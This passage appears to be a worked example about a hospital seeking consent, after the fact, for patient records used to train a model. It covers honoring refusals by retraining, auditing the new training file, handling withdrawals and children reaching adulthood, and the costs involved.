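| Agreed | 4,860 | Uses them for the stated purpose |
| Refused | 540 | Removes them from the training data |
| Reached but didn't reply | 3,600 | Leaves them out unless the committee approves use without consent |
| Not reached | 500 | Leaves them out unless the committee approves use without consent |
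| Died | 500 | Respects any known refusal; otherwise leaves them out unless the committee approves their use |

The hospital could truthfully announce that 90% of respondents agreed, but it has consent for only 48.6% of the records.

This model is small enough to retrain in a day, so the hospital can fully honor every refusal. It trains a new version on the 4,860 records and compares it with the old one. Suppose the old model identifies 71 of every 100 patients who return, and the new one identifies 70. That difference is a weak reason to use another 4,600 people's records without consent. If the new version did much worse for patients with rare diseases, the hospital could ask the committee to approve the use of more records. It would have to defend this as use without consent, and it still could not use the records of the 540 people who refused.

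The hospital then deletes the old model everywhere and tells the people who refused when it did so. An auditor checks by computer that none of their patient numbers are in the new training file. Some records may be listed under an old number or a misspelled name, so the auditor also searches by hand for 60 of the 540 people. If the hospital had missed 5% of the 540, the chance of finding at least one of them would be 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

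People can still withdraw their consent, and because the hospital promises to retrain every three months, a withdrawal should take effect within that time. The hospital also has to ask children again as they grow up. If parents consented for 450 children whose ages are evenly spread, about 25 of them turn 18 each year.

The hospital sends 14,000 letters in all, which cost €28,000 at €2 each. Handling 5,400 replies at five minutes each takes 450 hours, or €18,000 at €40 an hour. The total is €46,000, or €4.60 per record, before the cost of the audit and retraining. Asking before training would have cost about the same, and the hospital would have had to train the model only once.
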